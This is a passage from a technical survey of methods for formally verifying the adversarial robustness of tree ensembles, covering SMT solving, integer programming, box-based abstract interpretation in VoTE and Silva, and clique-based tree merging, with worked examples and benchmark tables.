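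Comparing models of similar accuracy is more reliable, because few images timed out. Among models with 95.6% to 95.8% accuracy, the solver proved 53% of images robust for 100 trees of depth 4 and left 3% undecided. It proved 39.5% robust for 20 trees of depth 10 and 27.5% for 18 trees of depth 20, with none undecided in either case. Deeper trees therefore made the model less robust on this dataset.

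In the published MNIST results, the row for 50 trees of depth 3 at ε = 3 cannot be right, because its figures of 24% proved, 0% undecided and 79% refuted add up to 103%. The 24% is probably a copying error, since it also appears at ε = 1 and 21% would bring the total to 100%.

Elsewhere, for 50 trees of depth 8, the proved share rises from 40% at ε = 3 to 42.5% at ε = 5. The true robust share cannot rise with the radius, because each region contains the smaller ones. The proved share rises because the solver timed out on some images at the smaller radius but finished them at the larger one. A proof at one radius also holds at smaller radii, and a counterexample also holds at larger ones, so reusing these results would settle some undecided cases without more solver runs.

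### Dividing the region when the solver stalls

Devos and colleagues, who later built Veritas, prune the trees for the current region and run the SMT solver with a time limit. If the solver does not finish, their procedure tries splitting the region at every threshold in the ensemble, counts the leaves that become unreachable on each side, and chooses the split with the highest total. It then repeats these steps on each part, and a cluster can process the parts in parallel.

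In the running example at ε = 0.07, splitting the region at x1 = 0.45 is enough to prove robustness. On the left side, each tree has one reachable leaf, and the score is 1.0 − 1.2 − 0.3 = −0.5. On the right side, tree 1 is fixed at −1.0 and the highest leaf of tree 2 is 0.8, so the score is at most −1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.5. If the procedure stops early, every part with an "unsatisfiable" answer is still certified, and the remaining parts show where verification is difficult.

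On 50 MNIST robustness questions, pruning removed about 80% of the model's roughly 5,000 leaves, and the solver handled the rest without dividing the input region. Division mattered for a model that predicts YouTube video views, where the question was whether adding a single word to any title and description could change the prediction a hundredfold. Pruning is less effective there because no fixed input limits the region, but dividing the region eliminated all timeouts.

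The main MNIST test used a boosted model of 50 trees with a 2.66% error rate. Devos and colleagues checked, for 250 digits and each of the nine wrong labels, whether changing every pixel by less than 10 could produce that label. Their method proved that no such change existed whenever that was true. Chen and colleagues' approximate method, which merges trees, could not do so in 5.7% of the cases.

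A second test allowed changes of up to 75 per pixel but less than 3,000 in total, and required the model to be at least 99% confident in the wrong label. The SMT method was more precise than Chen and colleagues' method in 36.3% of those cases, in large part because their method could not take the total or the confidence into account. The solver finished every question, in 10 to 45 seconds each.

The second test shows the main advantage of SMT over a verifier that accepts only boxes, which is that the formula can include constraints linking several features. A rule such as "the monthly payment cannot exceed monthly income" adds one inequality, and a one-hot group needs only the condition that exactly one column equals 1.

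Devos and colleagues also found that queries are hardest near the threshold where the answer changes from yes to no. On the Adult census data, they asked whether two people who differ only in sex could receive opposite income predictions, each with probability at least p. The solver easily found such pairs for p up to 0.8 and proved that none exist above 0.85, but between these values it did not finish within 20 minutes. Robustness queries are probably also hardest when ε is near r*, because a small region allows few combinations of leaves and a large one contains many counterexamples. A binary search for r* tests values of ε increasingly close to it, so it can take far longer than a check at one fixed ε.

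### Small tabular models

SMT has been fast on models with few features. Ignatiev and colleagues used Z3 to check explanations generated by Anchor, a heuristic tool. Each explanation lists feature values that are supposed to be enough to fix the prediction, so checking it amounts to verifying robustness in a region where those features stay fixed and all others can take any value. They trained boosted models with 50 trees of depth 3 per class on five tabular datasets. A check took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average for four datasets and 1.33 seconds for German credit data. Anchor's explanations were valid in 97% of cases on Lending Club loans and 0.3% on German credit data.

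Kumar applied SMT to models of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground toward a riverbank or similar open edge when an earthquake liquefies the soil. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, each described by four features: groundwater depth, distance to the open edge, slope and peak ground acceleration. The main model was an XGBoost ensemble of 100 trees of depth 5, with 2,380 leaves and 82.5% accuracy.

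The four properties covered the whole range of the data, not the neighbourhood of one site:

- Sites with groundwater deeper than 5 m should not receive a prediction of spreading.
- Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.
- Sites more than 2.5 km from an open edge with shaking below 0.35 g should not receive a prediction of spreading.
- The same should hold for such sites on nearly flat ground, which is a weaker requirement.

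Z3 found a violation of each property within a second. Testing can miss such violations, as it did for the third property, where a grid of 200 values per feature (1.6 billion points) took 184 seconds and found none, while Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations lie in a strip about 5 m wide in the distance feature, narrower than the grid's step of about 16 m.

Some proofs took longer. After Kumar retrained the model with a constraint that risk must rise with shaking, a direct proof of the second property took 480 seconds, because the formula needs two copies of the ensemble, one for each level of shaking. Checking the 100 trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total. This check is sound because the sum rises with shaking if every tree's output does. It is not complete, because the sum can rise even if one tree's output falls.

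The slowest query took 1,331 seconds and concerned a different type of additive model, whose formula had roughly ten times as many terms. After retraining, the constrained XGBoost model satisfied only the second property, and its accuracy dropped to 69.3%.

These times are not a reliable guide to tables with many features, because with four features the number of distinct regions stays modest. Kumar expects models with more features to need approximation.

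### Integer programming and the exact radius

An integer program minimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues use one to compute r* directly, without a binary search. Each distinct comparison in the ensemble has a variable p that is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 otherwise. Each leaf has a variable that is 1 if the input reaches it, and linear constraints tie the leaves to the comparisons on their paths. Another variable, b, represents the distance.

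In the running example every tree has a single split, so the leaf variables drop out. Let p1, p2 and p3 be 1 when x1 ≤ 0.45, x1 ≤ 0.55 and x2 ≤ 0.58 respectively. The program is:

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| minimise b | find the smallest distance |
| p1 ≤ p2 | x1 ≤ 0.45 implies x1 ≤ 0.55 |
| 0.2 + 2p1 − 2p2 − 0.7p3 ≥ 0 | the score is no longer negative |
| b ≥ 0.05(1 − p2 + p1) | x1 moves 0.05 unless it stays between 0.45 and 0.55 |
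| b ≥ 0.08(1 − p3) | x2 moves 0.08 if it crosses 0.58 |
| p1, p2, p3 are 0 or 1 | every comparison is true or false |

The third line holds only when p3 = 0 and p1 = p2. Both remaining choices give b = 0.08, which is r*. The method is exact because every output configuration corresponds to a permitted setting of the variables, and the solver minimises the distance over all of them. Chen and colleagues therefore use the integer program as the reference for their own lower bounds.

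The answer is exact only up to the solver's numerical tolerance. Kantchelian and colleagues add a margin of 0.0001 where an input must go strictly past a threshold. This margin is harmless for most data, but it is more than a tenth of the average r* of 0.00076 on webspam, so it should be chosen to fit the scale of the data.

### Why the linear relaxation is loose

If each p can take any value between 0 and 1, not just whole numbers, the problem becomes a linear program, called the relaxation. The relaxation still allows every solution of the integer program, so its minimum is never higher than the exact one and is therefore a certified radius.

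In the running example, the relaxation returns 0.057. It sets p3 = 2/7, so tree 3 outputs 2/7 of its −0.3 leaf plus 5/7 of its +0.4 leaf, or +0.2. That is just enough to raise the score to zero, and the relaxation counts only 5/7 of the 0.08 that x2 would really have to move. No input receives a blended output. In a large ensemble, hundreds of trees can blend leaves in this way, each at a fraction of the true distance.

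Chen and colleagues measured the resulting gap on nine datasets. For ordinary boosted models, the relaxed radius was between about 12% and 31% of r*. On breast-cancer data, it averaged 0.064, while r* averaged 0.210. On MNIST, training for robustness raised r* from 0.011 to 0.264 but raised the relaxed radius only from 0.003 to 0.019, so the relaxed radius reflected little of the improvement. The relaxation also saved little time, taking 332 seconds per MNIST image for the ordinary model, compared with 367 for the exact program.

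A loose relaxation also slows the exact solver. Integer-programming solvers use branch and bound, which solves the relaxation, picks a variable with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, fixing the variable to 0 in one and 1 in the other. The solver discards a subproblem when its relaxed minimum is no better than the best integer solution found so far. If the relaxed minima are far below the true minima, the solver can discard few subproblems and the search tree grows.

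Kantchelian and colleagues could not finish the search for a boosted model of 1,000 trees of depth 6, which they had trained on adversarial inputs. The search was still expanding after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the best solution it had found after an hour. That solution gives only an upper bound on r*. Certifying a radius from an unfinished run requires the solver's lower bound instead.

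### Solving times in recent work

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that integer programming took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds to verify the test sets, depending mostly on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long as boosted ensembles. The cause of this difference is unclear because the models also differed in the number and depth of their trees.

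Varshney and colleagues (2026) combine integer programming with SMT to test how sensitive a model is to changes in its features. According to Kumar, their method scales to ensembles of 800 trees and keeps counterexamples close to the training data. Because sensitivity differs from robustness around a given input, this scaling result does not carry over directly to the local certificates that VeriGB computes.

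## Splitting the region into boxes: abstract interpretation

VoTE and Silva are verifiers written for tree ensembles. General-purpose solvers treat an ensemble as a list of constraints, but VoTE and Silva use the fact that each leaf covers a box of inputs. They first bound the score over the whole perturbation region. If the bound is too loose to show whether the prediction is robust, they split the region into smaller boxes and bound the score on each. Both are based on abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot published in 1977 as a way to analyse programs without running them.

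### Calculating with a set of inputs

Abstract interpretation replaces a single input with a description of a set of inputs and runs each step of the program on that description. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese) illustrates this with a description that records only a number's sign. "Positive" plus "positive" gives "positive", but "positive" plus "negative" gives "any number", because the sum can fall on either side of zero. That answer is imprecise but correct because it is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every value that can occur and possibly some that cannot.

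For a tree ensemble, abstract interpretation describes a set of inputs as a box with one interval per feature. The abstract score of a box is an interval that contains the score of every input in the box. The verifier computes it by finding the leaves that the box overlaps in each tree, taking the lowest and highest leaf value per tree, and adding up the lows and the highs separately. The upper end is the tree-by-tree sum from the first section, so it can combine leaves that no single input reaches together. Refinement replaces a box with smaller boxes that together cover it and computes an interval for each.

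### Why boxes suit single-feature splits

The test x1 ≤ 0.45 cuts a box into two boxes, because it changes only one end of one interval in each piece. Following a box down a tree therefore finds exactly the leaves that its inputs reach. To represent the boxes exactly, Silva records whether each interval includes each of its endpoints, so it can store an interval such as "above 0.45, up to and including 0.57".

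A test on two features, such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1, cuts off a corner of the box, so the remaining shape is not a box. A verifier that uses only boxes must still include that corner, and may then reach leaves that no input in the remaining shape reaches. Ranzato and Zanella suggest describing the shape more precisely with octagons for tests on the sum or difference of two features, and with octahedra for sums of more features.

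With ordinary trees, the analysis loses precision only when it adds up the trees' outputs, because the interval does not record which inputs produced which leaf value. If a box reaches just one leaf in every tree, all its inputs have the same score. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) state as a lemma in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* that the boxes of the output configurations cover the input space without overlapping, and that each has one prediction and one confidence. Splitting boxes at the trees' own thresholds therefore gives exact scores after finitely many cuts.

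### The running example with two boxes

At ε = 0.07, adding up the trees over the whole region leaves the prediction undecided, as in the first section. The cut at x1 = 0.45 from the previous section settles it, and interval addition completes the proof without an SMT solver:

| Box | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Score interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | −1.0 to +1.0 | −1.2 to +0.8 | −0.3 | −2.5 to +1.5 | Undecided |
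| x1 ≤ 0.45 | +1.0 | −1.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 | Certified |
| x1 > 0.45 | −1.0 | −1.2 to +0.8 | −0.3 | −2.5 to −0.5 | Certified |

Two output configurations share the box x1 > 0.45, and since both have negative scores there is no need to separate them.

At ε = 0.1, the same cut leaves two undecided boxes, with score intervals from −0.5 to +0.2 on the left and from −2.5 to +0.2 on the right. Cutting the left box at x2 = 0.58 gives a lower piece that scores −0.5 and an upper piece that scores +0.2. Every input in the upper piece, where x1 is from 0.40 to 0.45 and x2 is above 0.58 and at most 0.60, is a counterexample, so the search can stop without examining the right box.

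### How VoTE enumerates the boxes

The first version of VoTE had no early stopping for robustness. For each test input, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani run these steps:

1. Start with the perturbation region as the box and a running total of zero.
2. Walk down the first tree, cutting the box at each threshold. If one side of a cut is empty, drop it, along with every leaf combination beneath it.
3. At a leaf, add its value to the total and continue with the remaining box at the root of the next tree.
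4. After the last tree, the total is the exact score of one output configuration. If it gives the wrong class, stop and return the box. Otherwise, go back to the latest node with an unexplored side.

When both sides of a cut contain inputs, VoTE takes the smaller side first, which Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani expected to reveal impossible combinations sooner. Compared with always going left, this made robustness checks on forests 1.4 to 2.5 times faster for a collision-detection task and 8 to 11 times faster for handwritten digits. The speedup was at most 1.2-fold for a property that always held, where VoTE has to visit every possible combination whatever the order. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from finding counterexamples sooner.

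The second version of VoTE, from Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's work on abstraction and refinement, checks each box between trees. It adds the exact total from the trees processed so far to an interval that bounds the total from the remaining trees. If the result determines the class, VoTE stops splitting that box. Otherwise, it splits the box using the next tree.

The collision data come from a simulation of two vehicles on curved paths, with six features, 30,000 training samples and 3,000 test samples. The robust share counts test samples that the model classifies correctly throughout a region with ε = 0.05, so it is a verified accuracy. These are some of the results:

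| Model | Depth | Trees | Accuracy | Robust at 0.05 | Full enumeration | With early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5 | 25 | 85.7% | 65.5% | 4 s | 1 s |
| Random forest | 10 | 20 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 s | 1 s |
| Random forest | 10 | 25 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 285 s | 1 s |
| Random forest | 15 | 25 | 92.9% | 35.1% | 1,637 s | 2 s |
| Boosted | 10 | 25 | 95.6% | 34.0% | 64 s | 1 s |
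| Boosted | 15 | 25 | 96.0% | 34.0% | 576 s | 5 s |

Early stopping changes only the running time, since the method is exact with or without it. Deeper forests are more accurate but less robust. Going from depth 5 to depth 15 raises accuracy by 7 points and lowers the robust share by 30 points.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspected overfitting and retrained the models with 25 noisy copies of each training sample. The robust share rose by up to 10.5 points for forests, but the deepest boosted models became slightly less robust. No model lost more than 1.2 points of accuracy. Full enumeration became much slower, going from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours for a forest of 25 trees of depth 20. They noticed that forests trained without noise had many branches that ended early, which left fewer combinations to enumerate.

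### Bounds and softmax

VoTE can also bound a whole model's output in a single pass over the leaves, without splitting the input region. For random forests, this was enough to show within a fraction of a second that every predicted probability lies between 0 and 1.

Boosted models with several classes need more care because they convert the classes' sums to probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each class's sum by the total of these exponentials. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove their bound for any monotonic conversion and count softmax as monotonic, but the proof does not apply because raising one class's sum lowers the other classes' probabilities. For example, suppose the sums of two classes each range from 0 to 1. Softmax gives both classes 0.5 when both sums are at their lowest and when both are at their highest, so the method computes 0.5 as both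 the lower and upper bound. But an input with sums 1 and 0 gets probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. A robustness verifier can avoid the problem by comparing the sums themselves, since softmax does not change which class is highest.

### When stopping early is still sound

At any point in the search, the finished boxes and the open ones together cover the region. With two classes and a negative prediction, the following rules hold:

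- A box whose upper end is below zero is finished, however many trees remain.
- The input is robust once every box is finished.
- A box whose lower end is above zero contains only counterexamples, so one such box is enough to refute robustness.
- If time runs out first, the highest upper end of any box is still a valid upper bound on the worst-case score. The input remains undecided unless that bound is below zero.

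Splitting a box further never makes the bound worse. The smaller boxes reach only leaves that the original box also reaches, so their intervals lie inside its interval. Dropping an open box, for example to save memory, would break soundness because the remaining boxes would no longer cover the region.

A bound can also be exact without being enough to decide robustness. In the running example at ε = 0.1, both boxes have an upper bound of +0.2 after the first cut. This is the true worst-case score, but the verifier cannot yet determine whether any input attains it.

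Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to the whole input space. Their tool, BoxQTE, estimates the share of inputs whose prediction stays the same under permitted changes, and can report lower and upper bounds on that share at any time.

### Silva's refinement and its proof

Silva handles any number of classes in a single run. As *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* describes it, the tool treats the ensemble as one huge tree, formed by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, and so on. This tree has too many leaves to explore in full for a large ensemble, so Silva works through it box by box:

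1. Find the reachable leaves of each tree, meaning those whose boxes overlap the current box.
2. Compute the lowest and highest possible score for each class.
3. Discard every class whose highest score is below another class's lowest. If four classes have the intervals 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4, only the first and third remain.
4. If only the predicted class remains, the box is finished. If the predicted class is gone, the whole box consists of counterexamples. Otherwise, replace the box with its intersections with the reachable leaf boxes of the next tree.

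The published pseudocode by Ranzato and Zanella departs from this in two places. It replaces a box with the leaf boxes, which extend outside the region, although the stated invariant requires the pieces to partition the original box. It also does not compare the classes again after the final cut, when all scores are exact. An implementation needs to intersect each leaf box with the original box and make this final comparison.

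Silva keeps a separate interval for each class, so it can make cuts that would be unnecessary if each leaf stored the class differences, as described above for random forests.

Silva uses best-first search, which picks the box that a heuristic rates most likely to contain a counterexample. The order in which it examines boxes does not affect its answer. For a robust input, the order does not reduce the work either, because Silva has to finish every box. Ranzato and Zanella leave the details of the heuristic to the source code.

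They prove the method sound and complete if the description can exactly represent both the perturbation region and the result of applying any of the trees' tests. Boxes meet both conditions when each split tests a single feature and the region is an L-infinity ball. The method is sound because the pieces always cover the region and no step discards a class that some input in the piece could receive. It is complete because, after the last tree, each remaining piece reaches one leaf per tree, so any wrong class still left belongs to a real input. With one-hot columns, a plain box also contains impossible records, so Silva can add a second description that requires exactly one column of each group to equal 1.

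When Silva refutes robustness, it returns a whole box of counterexamples. In the running example at ε = 0.1, this could be the upper-left piece described above. The user can replay many points from the box in the original library and see from its width whether the failure depends on one exact value. Ranzato and Zanella list counterexamples as an advantage over VoTE, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe the original VoTE as also returning the failing box.

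### MNIST results and the comparison with VoTE

Ranzato and Zanella repeated VoTE's experiments on the MNIST digits, again letting every pixel change by at most 1. VoTE had a time limit of seven hours for the full set of test images. For the two models that VoTE could not finish, Silva had a limit of 60 seconds per image.

| Model | Trees × depth | Robust, Silva | Time, Silva | Robust, VoTE | Time, VoTE |
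|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 25 × 10 | 24.2% | 20 s | 25.7% | 11 s |
| Random forest | 50 × 5 | 17.8% | 576 s | 14.2% | 833 s |
| Random forest | 50 × 10 | 30.2% | 4,353 s | 31.4% | 7,704 s |
| Random forest | 75 × 5 | 19.8% ± 0.4 | 8,289 s | – | over 7 hours |
| Boosted | 75 × 10 | 93.4% | 6 s | 91.9% | 116 s |
| Boosted | 100 × 10 | 93.0% | 147 s | 91.9% | 974 s |
| Boosted | 150 × 10 | 92.2% ± 0.4 | 9,459 s | – | over 7 hours |

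Silva was faster on most models, but the comparison was flawed. The models were trained separately, as noted earlier, and only Silva could stop working on a hard image and move on. A few such images can dominate the total time. In one of VoTE's slower runs, a single image took 34% of it. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) reran both tools on identical models in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, and VoTE was typically faster.

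How the model was trained can matter far more than the choice of tool. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's experiments, a boosted model of 50 trees of depth 10 was robust on 16.0% of the images, and VoTE took 23,292 seconds. Ranzato and Zanella's model of the same size was robust on over 92%, and VoTE took 5 seconds. The two models had almost equal accuracy, at 95.7% and 95.3%. One likely cause of the difference is the learning rate, which scales the contribution of each new tree. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it to 0.5 in their earlier study, whereas Ranzato and Zanella kept the default.

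Silva reports the uncertainty from timeouts as a ± margin. With a limit of one second per image, a forest of 50 trees of depth 25 had a robust share of 35.2% ± 1.7, counting images whose predictions stay unchanged, whether or not they are correct. Silva had therefore proved 33.5% of the images robust, and the undecided images could raise the share to at most 36.9%. A forest of the same size, trained using entropy instead of Gini impurity to choose splits, reached 43.1% ± 1.5 at almost the same accuracy. The two ranges do not overlap, so the second forest is more robust on these images regardless of how the undecided ones would be resolved.

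### Why the number of boxes explodes

Each tree can cut every existing box into as many pieces as the tree has leaves, so B trees of depth d can produce up to 2^(d·B) boxes, or 2^200 for 20 trees of depth 10. Most combinations of leaves are impossible when the trees test the same few features. For example, 100 trees with one split each, all at different thresholds, produce only 101 boxes if they all test the same feature, but 11^10 (about 26 billion) if their splits are spread evenly over ten features.

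Only thresholds inside the perturbation region can split it, which limits the growth in the number of boxes. But every feature may vary at once, so 30 features with one threshold each inside the region can produce 2^30 boxes, about a billion. Deeper trees add to the count because each level can double the number of leaves per tree and also brings new thresholds.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani measured how the number of boxes grows by having VoTE enumerate every box in the full input space for trees of depth 10. On the collision data, which has six features, the count grew exponentially with the number of trees, but each added tree multiplied it by a smaller factor. The growth did not slow in this way on the digits, which have 784 features. Enumeration was feasible for four trees, but they stopped the five-tree run after 72 hours. They therefore let only a window of 5 by 5 pixels change at a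 time in their first robustness tests on digits.

Early stopping removes much of this work, but it helps least for inputs whose score stays close to zero, because the interval for the remaining trees must become very narrow before it rules out a change of class.

Silva's results on the Sensorless dataset show the growth on tabular data. The dataset has 48 features from measurements of electric drives and 11 classes, and Ranzato and Zanella allowed each feature to change by 1% of its range. They ran only Silva, so these results do not compare it with VoTE. The table gives the time in seconds to verify all 10,000 test inputs for boosted models:

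| Trees | Depth 5 | Depth 6 | Depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 20 | 36 | 109 | 108 |
| 25 | 142 | 836 | 8,203 |
| 30 | 1,031 | 6,186 | 24,699 |

With 25 trees, adding two levels of depth made verification 58 times slower. At depth 5, doubling the trees from 15 to 30 made it over 150 times slower. These models are small, since practical boosted models often have hundreds of trees. Forests were easier to verify. One with 35 trees of depth 10 took 833 seconds, and one with 35 trees of depth 15 took 1,517 seconds. Ranzato and Zanella suggest that the boosted models were harder because CatBoost, the library that trained them, uses the same test across a whole level of a tree, so more leaves stay reachable.

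Few inputs took long to verify. For the model with 25 trees of depth 7, the slowest input took about 23 minutes, but 99.79% of inputs took less than 30 seconds each, so a 30-second limit would have left only about 0.2% undecided.

High accuracy did not imply robustness on this dataset. The model with 30 trees of depth 7 was correct on 99.1% of the test inputs, but both correct and robust on only 13.7%. The 35-tree forest of depth 10 reached 99.7% accuracy and 26.2% robustness.

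### Attackers written as programs

A box limits each feature separately, so it cannot represent an attacker with a fixed budget to spend across features. Calzavara and colleagues describe such an attacker with rules, each with a condition, an allowed change and a cost. In their census example, a person who works at most 40 hours a week can add an hour at a cost of 10, or raise a reported capital gain by 200 at a cost of 5. A budget of 20 allows two extra hours, four raises, or one hour and two raises. Their tool, TreeCert, translates the rules and the decision tree into a program and analyses it with polyhedra, which are sets defined by linear inequalities over several variables. Polyhedra can capture the fact that budget spent on one feature is unavailable for others. The analysis is sound, but it can report attacks that do not exist. On three tabular datasets, it wrongly flagged at most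 3% of the safe inputs and overestimated the error rate under attack by at most 0.02. It always finished within an hour, while an exact method that enumerates representative attacks took more than 12 hours on the census data at a budget of 100. Calzavara and colleagues tested only single trees. The method extends to ensembles, but Urban and Miné note that it is not complete there, unlike VoTE and Silva.

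## Merging trees: the max-clique formulation and multi-level bounds

Chen and colleagues combine trees, whereas VoTE and Silva divide the perturbation region into boxes. Their method splits the ensemble into small groups of trees, identifies which combinations of leaves a single input can reach in each group, and finds the group's exact highest score. The sum of these scores is an upper bound on the worst-case score. Larger groups give a tighter bound but take longer.

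### From leaves to cliques

The method represents the ensemble as a graph. Each leaf whose box overlaps the perturbation region is a node, weighted by the leaf's value, and an edge connects two nodes if their boxes overlap. Leaf boxes of the same tree never overlap, so edges only connect leaves of different trees. A clique is a set of nodes in which every pair has an edge. With K trees, a clique has at most K nodes, and a clique of K nodes contains one leaf from each tree.

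At ε = 0.07, the graph for the three-tree example has five nodes: +1.0 and −1.0 from tree 1, −1.2 and +0.8 from tree 2, and −0.3 from tree 3. An edge connects every pair of leaves from different trees except +1.0 and +0.8. That leaves three cliques of three nodes, with total weights of −0.5, −2.5 and −0.5. No total is positive, so the prediction is robust.

This reasoning requires every clique of K nodes to be an output configuration. An edge shows only that two boxes share an input, whereas a configuration needs one input that lies in all K boxes. For many shapes, overlap in pairs does not guarantee a common point. The three sides of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners, but no point lies on all three. Boxes aligned with the feature axes do guarantee one, and the proof handles one feature at a time:

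1. Each of the K boxes has an interval (l, r] for the feature. Find the interval with the largest lower end, and call that end m.
2. Every other interval overlaps this one, so its upper end must be greater than m.
3. The smallest upper end, s, is therefore also greater than m. Every interval starts at or below m and ends at or above s, so they all contain the values above m up to and including s.
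4. Repeat this for every feature and pick one common value each time. The resulting input lies in all K boxes, because a box limits each feature separately.

The intersection of the boxes is itself a box. The perturbation region is also a box and overlaps every node's box, so including it in the proof shows that the boxes share an input inside the region.

### How the cost grows with trees and features

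For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)} time. Here n^K is the maximum number of ways to pick one leaf from each tree, and (2Kn)^d comes from an earlier result about graphs whose nodes are boxes in d dimensions.

The exponent d comes from counting the possible lower corners of the output configurations' boxes. In each feature, the lower end of such a box is also the lower end of some leaf box, so with Kn leaves in total there are at most Kn possible values per feature and (Kn)^d possible corners. Two configurations cannot share a lower corner, because both boxes would then contain the inputs just above it, and boxes of different configurations do not overlap. There are therefore at most (Kn)^d configurations. In the three-tree example, x1 has three possible lower ends (none, 0.45 and 0.55) and x2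 has two (none and 0.58), which allows 3 × 2 = 6 configurations, the same number as in the first section.

The bound is small only for very few trees or very few features:

| Trees (K) | Leaves per tree (n) | Features (d) | n^K | (2Kn)^d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 30 | 262,144 | about 10^77 |
| 100 | 64 | 2 | about 10^180 | 164 million |
| 100 | 64 | 4 | about 10^180 | about 3 × 10^16 |
| 100 | 64 | 30 | about 10^180 | about 10^123 |

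This is consistent with the NP-completeness proof by Kantchelian and colleagues, because their reduction uses a separate feature for every 3-SAT variable, so d grows with the problem.

Only features that can vary within the region count towards d. If the region fixes a feature at one value, every remaining leaf box contains that value, so no two of these boxes are disjoint along that feature. Checking whether changes to income and account balance alone could flip a loan decision is therefore a problem with d = 2, even if the record has 50 columns.

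The earlier test for unimportant features is easier still, because it frees one feature at a time, so d = 1. Chen and colleagues applied it to handwritten digits and found fewer important pixels than with the usual importance score, which averages the gain from a model's splits on a pixel. That score describes the whole model and provides no guarantee about a particular image.

### Merging in levels

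To enumerate the cliques, the algorithm compares each leaf of the first tree with each leaf of the second. For every overlapping pair, it stores the shared box and the sum of the two values. It then compares the stored boxes with the leaves of the third tree, and repeats this for each remaining tree. Suppose three trees have eight leaves each, and 20 of the 64 pairs from the first two trees overlap. Adding the third tree then takes 160 comparisons, instead of 512 for all combinations of three leaves. The algorithm keeps a list of the overlapping combinations in memory, while VoTE visits the same combinations one at a time.

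With hundreds of trees the full list is far too long, so Chen and colleagues stop merging early:

1. Discard the leaves that do not overlap the region.
2. Divide the K trees into groups of T trees.
3. Enumerate the cliques of T leaves in each group. Replace each clique with a pseudo-node, which has the shared box as its box and the sum of the leaf values as its weight.
4. Each group now behaves like a single tree with the pseudo-nodes as its leaves. Group these merged trees T at a time and repeat step 3, until L levels are complete.
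5. Take the highest weight in each remaining group and add these up.

After L levels of merging, ⌈K/T^L⌉ groups remain. The result is the tree-by-tree sum if no trees are merged and the exact worst-case score if only one group remains. Stopping earlier is sound because every input in the region reaches one pseudo-node per group, whose value cannot exceed the group's maximum. Merging never loosens the bound, since the maximum of a merged group cannot exceed the sum of its parts' maxima.

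The running example at ε = 0.07 shows how much the choice of groups can matter:

| Trees merged | Highest weight in each group | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.0, +0.8, −0.3 | +1.5 | Undecided |
| 1 and 2 | −0.2, −0.3 | −0.5 | Robust |
| 1 and 3 | +0.7, +0.8 | +1.5 | Undecided |
| 2 and 3 | +0.5, +1.0 | +1.5 | Undecided |

Merging trees 1 and 2 removes the impossible pair of +1.0 and +0.8. Merging trees 1 and 3 removes no pairs, because tree 1 tests only x1 and tree 3 tests only x2, so every leaf of one overlaps every leaf of the other. In general, merging two trees can tighten the bound only if they test a common feature. The published pseudocode groups trees in the order they appear in the model. Any grouping is sound, so an implementation could instead group trees that share features.

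### The dynamic-programming bound

Step 5 ignores whether pseudo-nodes from different groups overlap. Chen and colleagues also give a tighter version that checks this, but only between neighbouring groups. It goes through the groups in order and stores a running total for each node i:

total(i) = weight(i) + the highest total(j) among nodes j of the previous group that overlap i

The calculation uses dynamic programming, building each total from stored partial results, and the highest total in the last group is the bound. The bound is valid because the paths considered include every output configuration. It can still be too high, because a path may contain two nodes that do not overlap if their groups are not adjacent.

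In the running example at ε = 0.07, this method certifies the input without merging any trees. The totals for tree 1 are +1.0 and −1.0. In tree 2, the −1.2 leaf overlaps both leaves of tree 1, so its total is −1.2 + 1.0 = −0.2. The +0.8 leaf overlaps only the −1.0 leaf, so its total is also −0.2. Tree 3 adds −0.3, which gives a bound of −0.5. But if tree 3 comes between the other two, the calculation never checks which leaves of trees 1 and 2 overlap, and the bound is +1.5 again.

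### Speed and tightness on nine datasets

Chen and colleagues compared merging with the integer program that computes r* exactly, on XGBoost models with trees of depth 4 to 8. The table gives averages per input for ordinarily trained models, with the simple sum in step 5. The merging times include all ten steps of the binary search for the radius.

| Dataset | Features | Trees | T | L | Certified radius | r* | Share of r* | Time, merging | Time, integer program |
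|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 99% | 0.001 s | 0.012 s |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 86% | 0.018 s | 0.061 s |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 60 | 2 | 2 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 87% | 0.101 s | 4.64 s |
| covtype | 54 | 80 | 2 | 3 | 0.022 | 0.028* | 79% | 3.39 s | 355 s* |
| webspam | 254 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.00076 | 66% | 0.404 s | 47.2 s |
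| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 4 | 1 | 0.0022 | 0.0028* | 79% | 1.29 s | 68 min* |
| MNIST | 784 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.011* | 100% | 5.14 s | 367 s* |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.014* | 86% | 11.8 s | 1,150 s* |
| MNIST, 2 vs. 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 81% | 0.585 s | 23.0 s |

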